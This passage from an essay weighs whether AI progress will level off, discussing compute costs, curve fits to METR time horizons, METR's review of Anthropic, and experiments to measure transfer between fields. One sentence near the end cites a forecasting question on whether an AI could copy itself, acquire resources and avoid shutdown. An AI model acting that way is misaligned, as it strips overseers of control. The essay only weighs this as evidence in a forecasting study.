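A more general worry is that developers will run out of what they need to train better models. In the 2025 AAAI survey, researchers who doubted that current approaches would reach AGI cited diminishing returns from hardware and good data. Silver and Sutton argued the same year that human data was approaching its limits as a source of progress.

Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion tokens. If each new generation needed ten times as much text, the next two would need 150 trillion and 1,500 trillion. The useful part of the web isn't growing nearly that fast, so developers can't keep up such increases for long. A shortage of human text could also keep models close to human level, since imitating people helps less where everyone makes the same mistake or lacks the same skill. But reinforcement learning produces training data from the model's own attempts, so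 developers need less new text and more computing power.

Spending on computing power can't grow quickly forever. A company that spent $100 billion this year and tripled its budget annually would need $8.1 trillion four years from now. Revenue is also growing fast, but no company could earn enough to cover that budget.

If spending stopped growing, though, progress would probably slow rather than stop. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of AI computing in general falls fourfold a year. If the cost of training falls at that rate, a company with a flat budget can do four times as much training each year as the year before, and a company that triples its budget every year can do 12 times as much. Ruan and colleagues found that ability rises with the logarithm of computing within families of base models. If that relationship holds here, the company with the flat budget would improve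 about 56 per cent as fast as the other (log 4 / log 12).

This estimate is probably optimistic, because some of the fall in costs comes from research that also depends on growing budgets. Still, there is no particular reason for money or chips to run out just when models reach human level. If developers had to stop now, their models would be far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

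### Fitting a curve to past progress

Instead of looking for a cause, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, looked for signs of levelling off in METR's measurements of time horizons. METR had fitted an exponential curve, which keeps doubling at a steady rate. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve, which starts in the same way but bends towards a ceiling. It can be written as

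h = L / (1 + 2^(−n))

where h is the horizon, L is the ceiling and n is the number of doubling times since the curve's midpoint, or inflection, where its growth begins to slow. Well before the midpoint, n is a large negative number, the 1 hardly matters, and h is almost equal to L · 2^n, which is an exponential. The table shows the two curves for a ceiling of 16 hours.

| Doubling times from the midpoint | Exponential | S-curve |
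|---|---|---|
| **4 before** | 1 hour | 56 minutes |
| **2 before** | 4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| **At the midpoint** | 16 hours | 8 hours |
| **2 after** | 64 hours | 12.8 hours |
| **4 after** | 256 hours | 15.1 hours |

Early on, the curves differ by a few minutes, much less than the measurement error. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates a time horizon of about 12 hours for the best public models of early 2026, with a range of 5 to 61 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) also questions the individual estimates and offers replacements from new statistical models fitted to METR's data.

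Ge and colleagues placed the midpoint of their S-curve at 6 June 2025. The curve fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential did, but they chose it to minimise squared errors in the horizons themselves, while METR fitted the logarithms of the horizons. Under Ge and colleagues' method, an error of half an hour counts equally whether a model's horizon is four minutes or three hours, so the few newest models largely determine the curve. The data ended in November 2025, less than six months after the estimated midpoint.

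Later measurements contradict this curve. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so with a midpoint in June 2025, the horizon could at most double after that. In December 2025, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its corrected estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, is about 12 hours, two and a half times as long. These two estimates are too uncertain to be decisive alone, but by November 2026 METR was reporting success on tasks that take a person about a working week, more than eight times Opus 4.5's horizon.

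Some of that growth may not be real. Metavert reports that METR reviewed apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. But the measured horizon would have to be several times too long for the curve to fit.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a second model, with one S-curve for the abilities of base models and another for reasoning. Overall ability depends on their product, so reasoning can keep progress going after base models level off. They placed the midpoint of the first curve in November 2024 and that of the second in June 2026. The projection stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, so Opus 4.6's result could not refute it. The week-long tasks are much stronger evidence against it, because they came after progress in reasoning should have begun to slow.

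The researchers presented this as a plausible alternative to METR's forecast and acknowledged that they had too little data to test either properly. Their warning about extrapolation is still sound. If progress has depended on a series of breakthroughs, anyone who extends a past exponential trend is assuming that new breakthroughs will come often enough to sustain it. The new measurements show that this particular slowdown didn't happen, but they can't rule out a later one.

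### METR's study of Anthropic

METR had a chance to look for the causes of a slowdown inside a leading company. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, it examined Anthropic's data on training, computing and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff. Mowshowitz quotes METR's report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

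METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's very uncertain estimate of that share as about 80 per cent. If this is right, AI that is better at research could partly make up for slower growth in spending.

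METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and the computing power used for training and experiments. It found no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This is the most direct evidence available against an early plateau, but METR was not confident in the finding because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

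Outsiders can't check the finding either. Anthropic had the right to redact the report and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including its analysis of bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic also had a reason to want investors to believe in rapid progress, because it was about to sell shares to the public. METR did not accept payment for its work, though KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* notes that AI companies give it access to their models.

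According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls, reporting that they were around 12 times as productive with the newest internal model. METR treated this as very weak evidence. People answered quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

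Even the twofold figure may exaggerate the change. METR cautions, according to Infobae, that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow and that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check. The acceleration is therefore good evidence against a plateau in programming and mathematics, but weak evidence about plant breeding, where there would still be only one harvest a year even with a better model.

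## What evidence would change each side's mind?

After Barber's survey in January 2025, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI suggested a follow-up. Barber should ask the experts for experiments that they would expect to turn out one way if transfer is weak and another way if it is strong. Bayes's rule gives the reason such experiments are worth more than another high score:

odds after = odds before × P(result | strong transfer) / P(result | weak transfer)

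Someone who puts the odds of strong transfer at 1 to 4, and then sees a result that is four times as likely if transfer is strong as if it is weak, should move to even odds. Both sides expect a model to get better at programming after its developer buys many programming problems, so that result is about equally likely either way and gives neither side much reason to change its mind.

The table lists five tests. Where it calls a design an illustration, no disputant has agreed to it.

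| Test | Origin | If transfer is strong | If transfer is weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Train on many fields, test on one left out** | Illustration, in the spirit of Besiroglu's suggestion | Most of the gain from direct training appears anyway | Little of it appears |
| **Train on old texts, ask for later discoveries** | Demis Hassabis | Large enough models make some of them | Models restate the ideas of their time |
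| **Learn a new job** | Patel's and Hassabis's emphasis on learning; the design is an illustration | Models need about as much practice as people | Models need many times more |
| **Follow judgement tasks over time** | METR's tasks; the comparison is an illustration | Judgement improves along with checkable skills | The gap widens |
| **Watch what developers buy** | Patel's argument; the measure is an illustration | Each new field takes less practice than the last | Each takes about as much |

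### Leaving one field out

To measure transfer into law, a developer could train one copy of a model on many fields other than law, give another copy the same amount of training on law alone, and test both on law. The transfer ratio is

T = (score after other fields − score before) / (score after law − score before)

If the model starts at 30 per cent and reaches 42 after training on the other fields but 60 after training on law, T is 12/30, or 0.4. Training on the other fields produced two-fifths of the gain that direct training would have.

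The two sides would have to agree beforehand on which values of T count as weak or strong transfer. A value below 0.2 could reasonably count as weak, since a model might gain that much just by learning how to format its answers. With a value above 0.7, a developer could skip most of the training in law, which is what people usually mean by strong transfer. The law test would also have to be long, because if T measured 0.4 on 200 questions, the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7, while 2,000 questions would narrow that range to about 0.3 to 0.5.

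*The Imitation Game* (2026) provides real numbers for a simpler version with two fields. After reinforcement learning on reasoning problems built from code, a model with 4 billion weights improved from 64.2 to 69.0 per cent in mathematics. A copy trained on mathematics reached 68.3. T is therefore 4.8/4.1, or 1.17, which suggests that training on code improved mathematics more than training on mathematics did. In the other direction, mathematics training lowered the programming score by 1.1 points, while code training raised it by 2.4, so T is −0.46. Both results rest on small changes in score. The first also depends heavily on one contest, the AIME, and T falls to about 0.74 without it.

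A longer test would reduce that kind of noise, but it would not correct for overlap between the held-out field and the pretraining data. A model might have learned enough law in pretraining to answer half the questions, but score only 30 per cent because it puts many answers in the wrong form. Training in any field would correct the form and raise the score to 50, and training on law would also add legal skill and raise it to 60. T would then be (50 − 30)/(60 − 30), or 0.67, which is nearly strong, even though the other fields taught the model no legal reasoning. To correct for this, researchers could train a third copy only to put its answers in the right form, and use its score of 50 as the starting score. T would then be (50 − 50)/(60 − 50), or zero.

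Researchers can also avoid overlap by inventing the material. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) taught models invented algorithms based on the digits of a number, using nine examples in Python, then asked for the same algorithms in nine other programming languages. The capable models wrote every algorithm in more than one of these languages, while a control model showed no sign of generalising. The models can't have remembered the algorithms from training, because the algorithms were new. But the models already knew the other languages, so this is near transfer.

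Another option is to vary the pretraining. *Post-training is (Massive) Supervised Learning* (2026) did this with models that were then trained on either mathematics or code, including some with no pretraining. All of them failed in whichever subject this later training left out. Sceptics about transfer can fairly cite this result, but it doesn't show that a lack of pretraining prevents transfer, because the pretrained models failed too.

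### Relativity from a library that ends in 1911

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a test that an AI should not be able to pass from memory. The AI would be trained only on knowledge available up to 1911, then asked to derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposed a similar test using known scientific breakthroughs in general. A pass would also be evidence against a ceiling at human level, because nobody whose work the model had read knew the answer.

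Tom Zahavy, who also works at Google DeepMind, predicts unusually clearly that language models will fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) distinguishes deduction from given premises, induction from many cases, and abduction, which means thinking of a new explanation. He considers language models "structurally incapable" of abduction, but concedes that a modern one could plausibly work out the consequences of Einstein's assumptions if it were given them. Testers should therefore run the experiment both with and without those assumptions. A language model that succeeded without them would refute his prediction.

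Today's best models can't take the test, because their training data covers relativity. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out that telling a model to pretend it is 1911 does not reliably remove what it knows. Another approach is to disguise the problem. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues turned landmark discoveries into puzzles without the field's own terms. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) illustrates how hard relativity is to disguise. A model with 20 billion weights had to pick which of two rival theories reinterpreted the known facts. It was right 87 per cent of the time with the real names and 48 per cent, no better than guessing, without them. But it always got relativity right, because it could recognise the formula whatever the symbols were called.

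Several teams have therefore trained models from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has 7 billion weights and was trained on 54 billion tokens. Its cut-off is close to the one Hassabis named.

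These models are far too weak for his test. On a set of easy school science questions, where guessing earns about 25 per cent, TypewriterLM scored 43.3 per cent and talkie 55.8. A modern model with 4 billion weights scored 77.4. We wouldn't expect a model that struggles with school science to discover general relativity, so we would learn very little about transfer if it failed. There may not be enough old text to train a much stronger model. Levine and colleagues think they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as good as the original ChatGPT. Scanning errors also make the text less useful for training. In their experiments, raw machine-scanned text was only 30 per cent as useful as text that people had transcribed, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 per cent.

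If a model did pass, critics would suspect that later text had leaked into its training data. Talkie's answers correctly name the American president of 1936 and include some details of the Second World War, probably because of misdated documents or introductions that editors added later. To reduce this risk, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues removed library stamps and other modern additions from their texts. They also restricted the answers in TypewriterLM's later training to words from the old source passages, plus a short list of function words.

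Even checking a cut-off is difficult. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cut-off by measuring how well it predicted histories compiled after that year. If the cut-off is clean, these histories should become harder to predict once they pass 1840. But they also became harder to predict for models of older text whose training data did not end in 1840, so this change alone can't show that a cut-off is clean.

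Results on physics are poor so far. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's summary of a report in *Nature*, describes a model that Michael Hla trained on texts from before 1900. He told it about observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model mostly failed and often imitated the language of old physics, though it once proposed that light breaks up into independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. In a related experiment without historical texts, Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and his colleagues tested a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's laws. It produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each system.

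An easier task may be more informative for now because it measures partial success, so researchers can track how scores change as models grow. Levine and colleagues showed models trained on old texts a few Python functions and asked them to write others, with 100 attempts at each. The models did much worse than modern ones of the same design, though scores rose slowly with model size. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, a model saw a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions, but a one-character change is weak evidence for that.

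Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, suggests testing models on a discovery too recent to be in their training data and seeing whether they start to generate the right questions. This would let developers test their strongest models. But earlier papers often contain hints of a discovery, and experts may disagree about how large a step remained. Mullainathan called AI's result on the Erdős conjecture a real conceptual advance, but also said it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature.

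### Practice on a new job

Patel and Sutskever think the main weakness of current models is how much practice they need. In an interview with CMSWire, Hassabis also stressed learning, calling it "almost a defining feature" of AGI.

An insurance office that has just invented its own claims procedure could provide a test. A new employee and a model would get the same manual and the same corrections, and the testers would count how many claims each handled before getting 19 out of 20 right. If the employee needed 50 claims and the model 60, Patel would have to give up his objection for jobs of this kind, but if the model needed 5,000, he would have good evidence for his objection. ARC Prize wrongly expected people to remain more efficient than AI at its games, so guesses about jobs could easily be wrong too.

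The model may have read thousands of similar manuals, while the employee may have filed a claim herself. Running the test at several offices with very different procedures would make any one head start matter less. The two sides might also disagree about whether simulated practice counts, so the testers would need a rule for it. For example, a developer could have a model invent 100,000 claims overnight and train on them.

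Researchers have already measured transfer on a tiny scale, by how much it reduces the practice a model needs to learn something new. *Nothing from Something* (2026) trained models on arithmetic with the digits 1 to 9 and then introduced zero. Models that had first learned from ordinary language needed about half as many examples with zero as the others did to reach the same accuracy.

### Judgement and training budgets

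In February 2026, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that she doubted AI research would be fully automated that year, partly because AI still seemed worse than human researchers at skills such as "research judgment" and "creativity". Steady progress on such skills should therefore change her forecast, and METR has begun to test for it.

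To test for transfer, METR would have to give successive models the same judgement tasks and plot their scores beside those for checkable tasks. If training on mathematics and code improves judgement, the two sets of scores should rise together, perhaps with a delay. But developers also train models on open-ended work, which would produce the same pattern without any transfer. Only a company that withheld this open-ended training from one copy of a model could tell which explanation was right.

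The set of tasks would have to be much larger than today's. *TASTE*, the test of judgement about research proposals, has 92 pairs. Researchers would need more than 700 to tell whether an improvement from 60 to 65 per cent was due to chance, and each pair took them about an hour to judge in the original study.

Another possible sign of transfer, based on Patel's argument about spending, is that developers stop buying separate training for each field. But they could keep buying it even if skills transfer well, and spending could fall without any transfer. Branwen wrote in Barber's follow-up discussion that the important question is how cheaply developers can set up verifiers or judge models for each new domain. If verifiers became 90% cheaper, a company's bill might shrink while its models needed just as much practice as before. The amount of practice needed per new field is therefore a better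 measure than spending, if companies will publish it.

### How earlier predictions turned out

Both sides have made mistakes. Sceptics have tended to say that language models would never do a particular task, while optimists have tended to expect useful work too soon.

| Date | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **About 2020** | Some researchers: no pure language model will correctly complete "Three plus five equals" | Wrong |
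| **2023** | Many optimists: software such as AutoGPT will turn language models into effective agents | Disappointing a year later; coding agents won over Karpathy in December 2025 |
| **Mid-2024** | *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*: 10 per cent chance that language models alone solve 85 per cent of the ARC puzzles before hybrid systems do | o3 scored 87.5 per cent in December 2024, but above the cost limit |
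| **March 2025** | Anthropic: AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027 | Not settled |
| **January 2026** | Zahavy: language models can't make Einstein's leap | No adequate test yet |
| **January 2026** | Cotra: a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About 12 hours by February and a working week by November |
| **February 2026** | Cotra: over 100 hours by the end of the year | Not shown by METR's November results |

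The entries from 2020 and 2023 come from *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, which advises readers to be suspicious by default when someone says that language models can never do something. We can't judge from the table which side forecasts better, because people remember striking failures better than dull successes.

Cotra's forecasts are unusually informative because she gave ranges. In January, her 20th percentile was around 15 hours and her 80th was around 40. METR's November estimate of about a working week is close to the top of that range. She was too cautious in January and may have overcorrected in February, but METR changed its tasks in the meantime, so the figures are not strictly comparable.

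### Why some results moved nobody

*Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* caricatures the dispute as a conversation. The sceptic says language models will never solve some task, the enthusiast replies that they just did, and the sceptic says that doesn't count and names another. The essay then describes people arguing the same way about insertion sort, a simple method of putting lists in order. A sceptic who says insertion sort will never sort a million items is wrong, but it does take on the order of N² steps for N items, while better methods take about N log₂ N. For a million items, that is a trillion steps against 20 million. The sceptic has a good point about the method's efficiency but keeps stating it as a mistaken prediction about what the method can do.

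The real objection to language models may similarly be that they need too much training. If so, a list of solved tasks doesn't answer it, and sceptics who name such tasks are proposing the wrong test. They would do better to say how much practice they think a task should take. Otherwise, if they still object after a model solves the task, it is hard to tell whether they are clarifying their original objection or changing their standard.

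Other results persuaded few people because the tests had faults or the models might have seen the answers. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public ARC puzzles, for example. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* also cited models' failures at planning trips and meetings, until a reader found faults in the questions. One question depended on a travel time that it didn't give. Another asked for stays of five, four and seven days in a 14-day trip, which works only if some days count for two cities. The essay acknowledges in a footnote that the disguised block puzzles were needlessly hard, since some versions replaced ordinary words with random strings, which would make them too difficult for most people.

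Sometimes nobody had agreed on the test conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games depended heavily on the harness, so each side could choose the score it preferred. Marcus and Brundage avoided part of this problem by agreeing on ten tasks for their 2024 bet.

In an adversarial collaboration published in 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20 per cent and the sceptical group at 0.12 per cent. Together they discussed their reasons and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

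Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the participants' best questions was whether evaluators would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close the gap by only about 5 per cent, or one percentage point out of 20. Much of their disagreement was about what would happen decades later, which no result before 2030 could settle. Transfer should be easier to test, since developers can run a held-out-field experiment in months. Both sides would still need to say in advance what value of T they expect and what value would change their minds.
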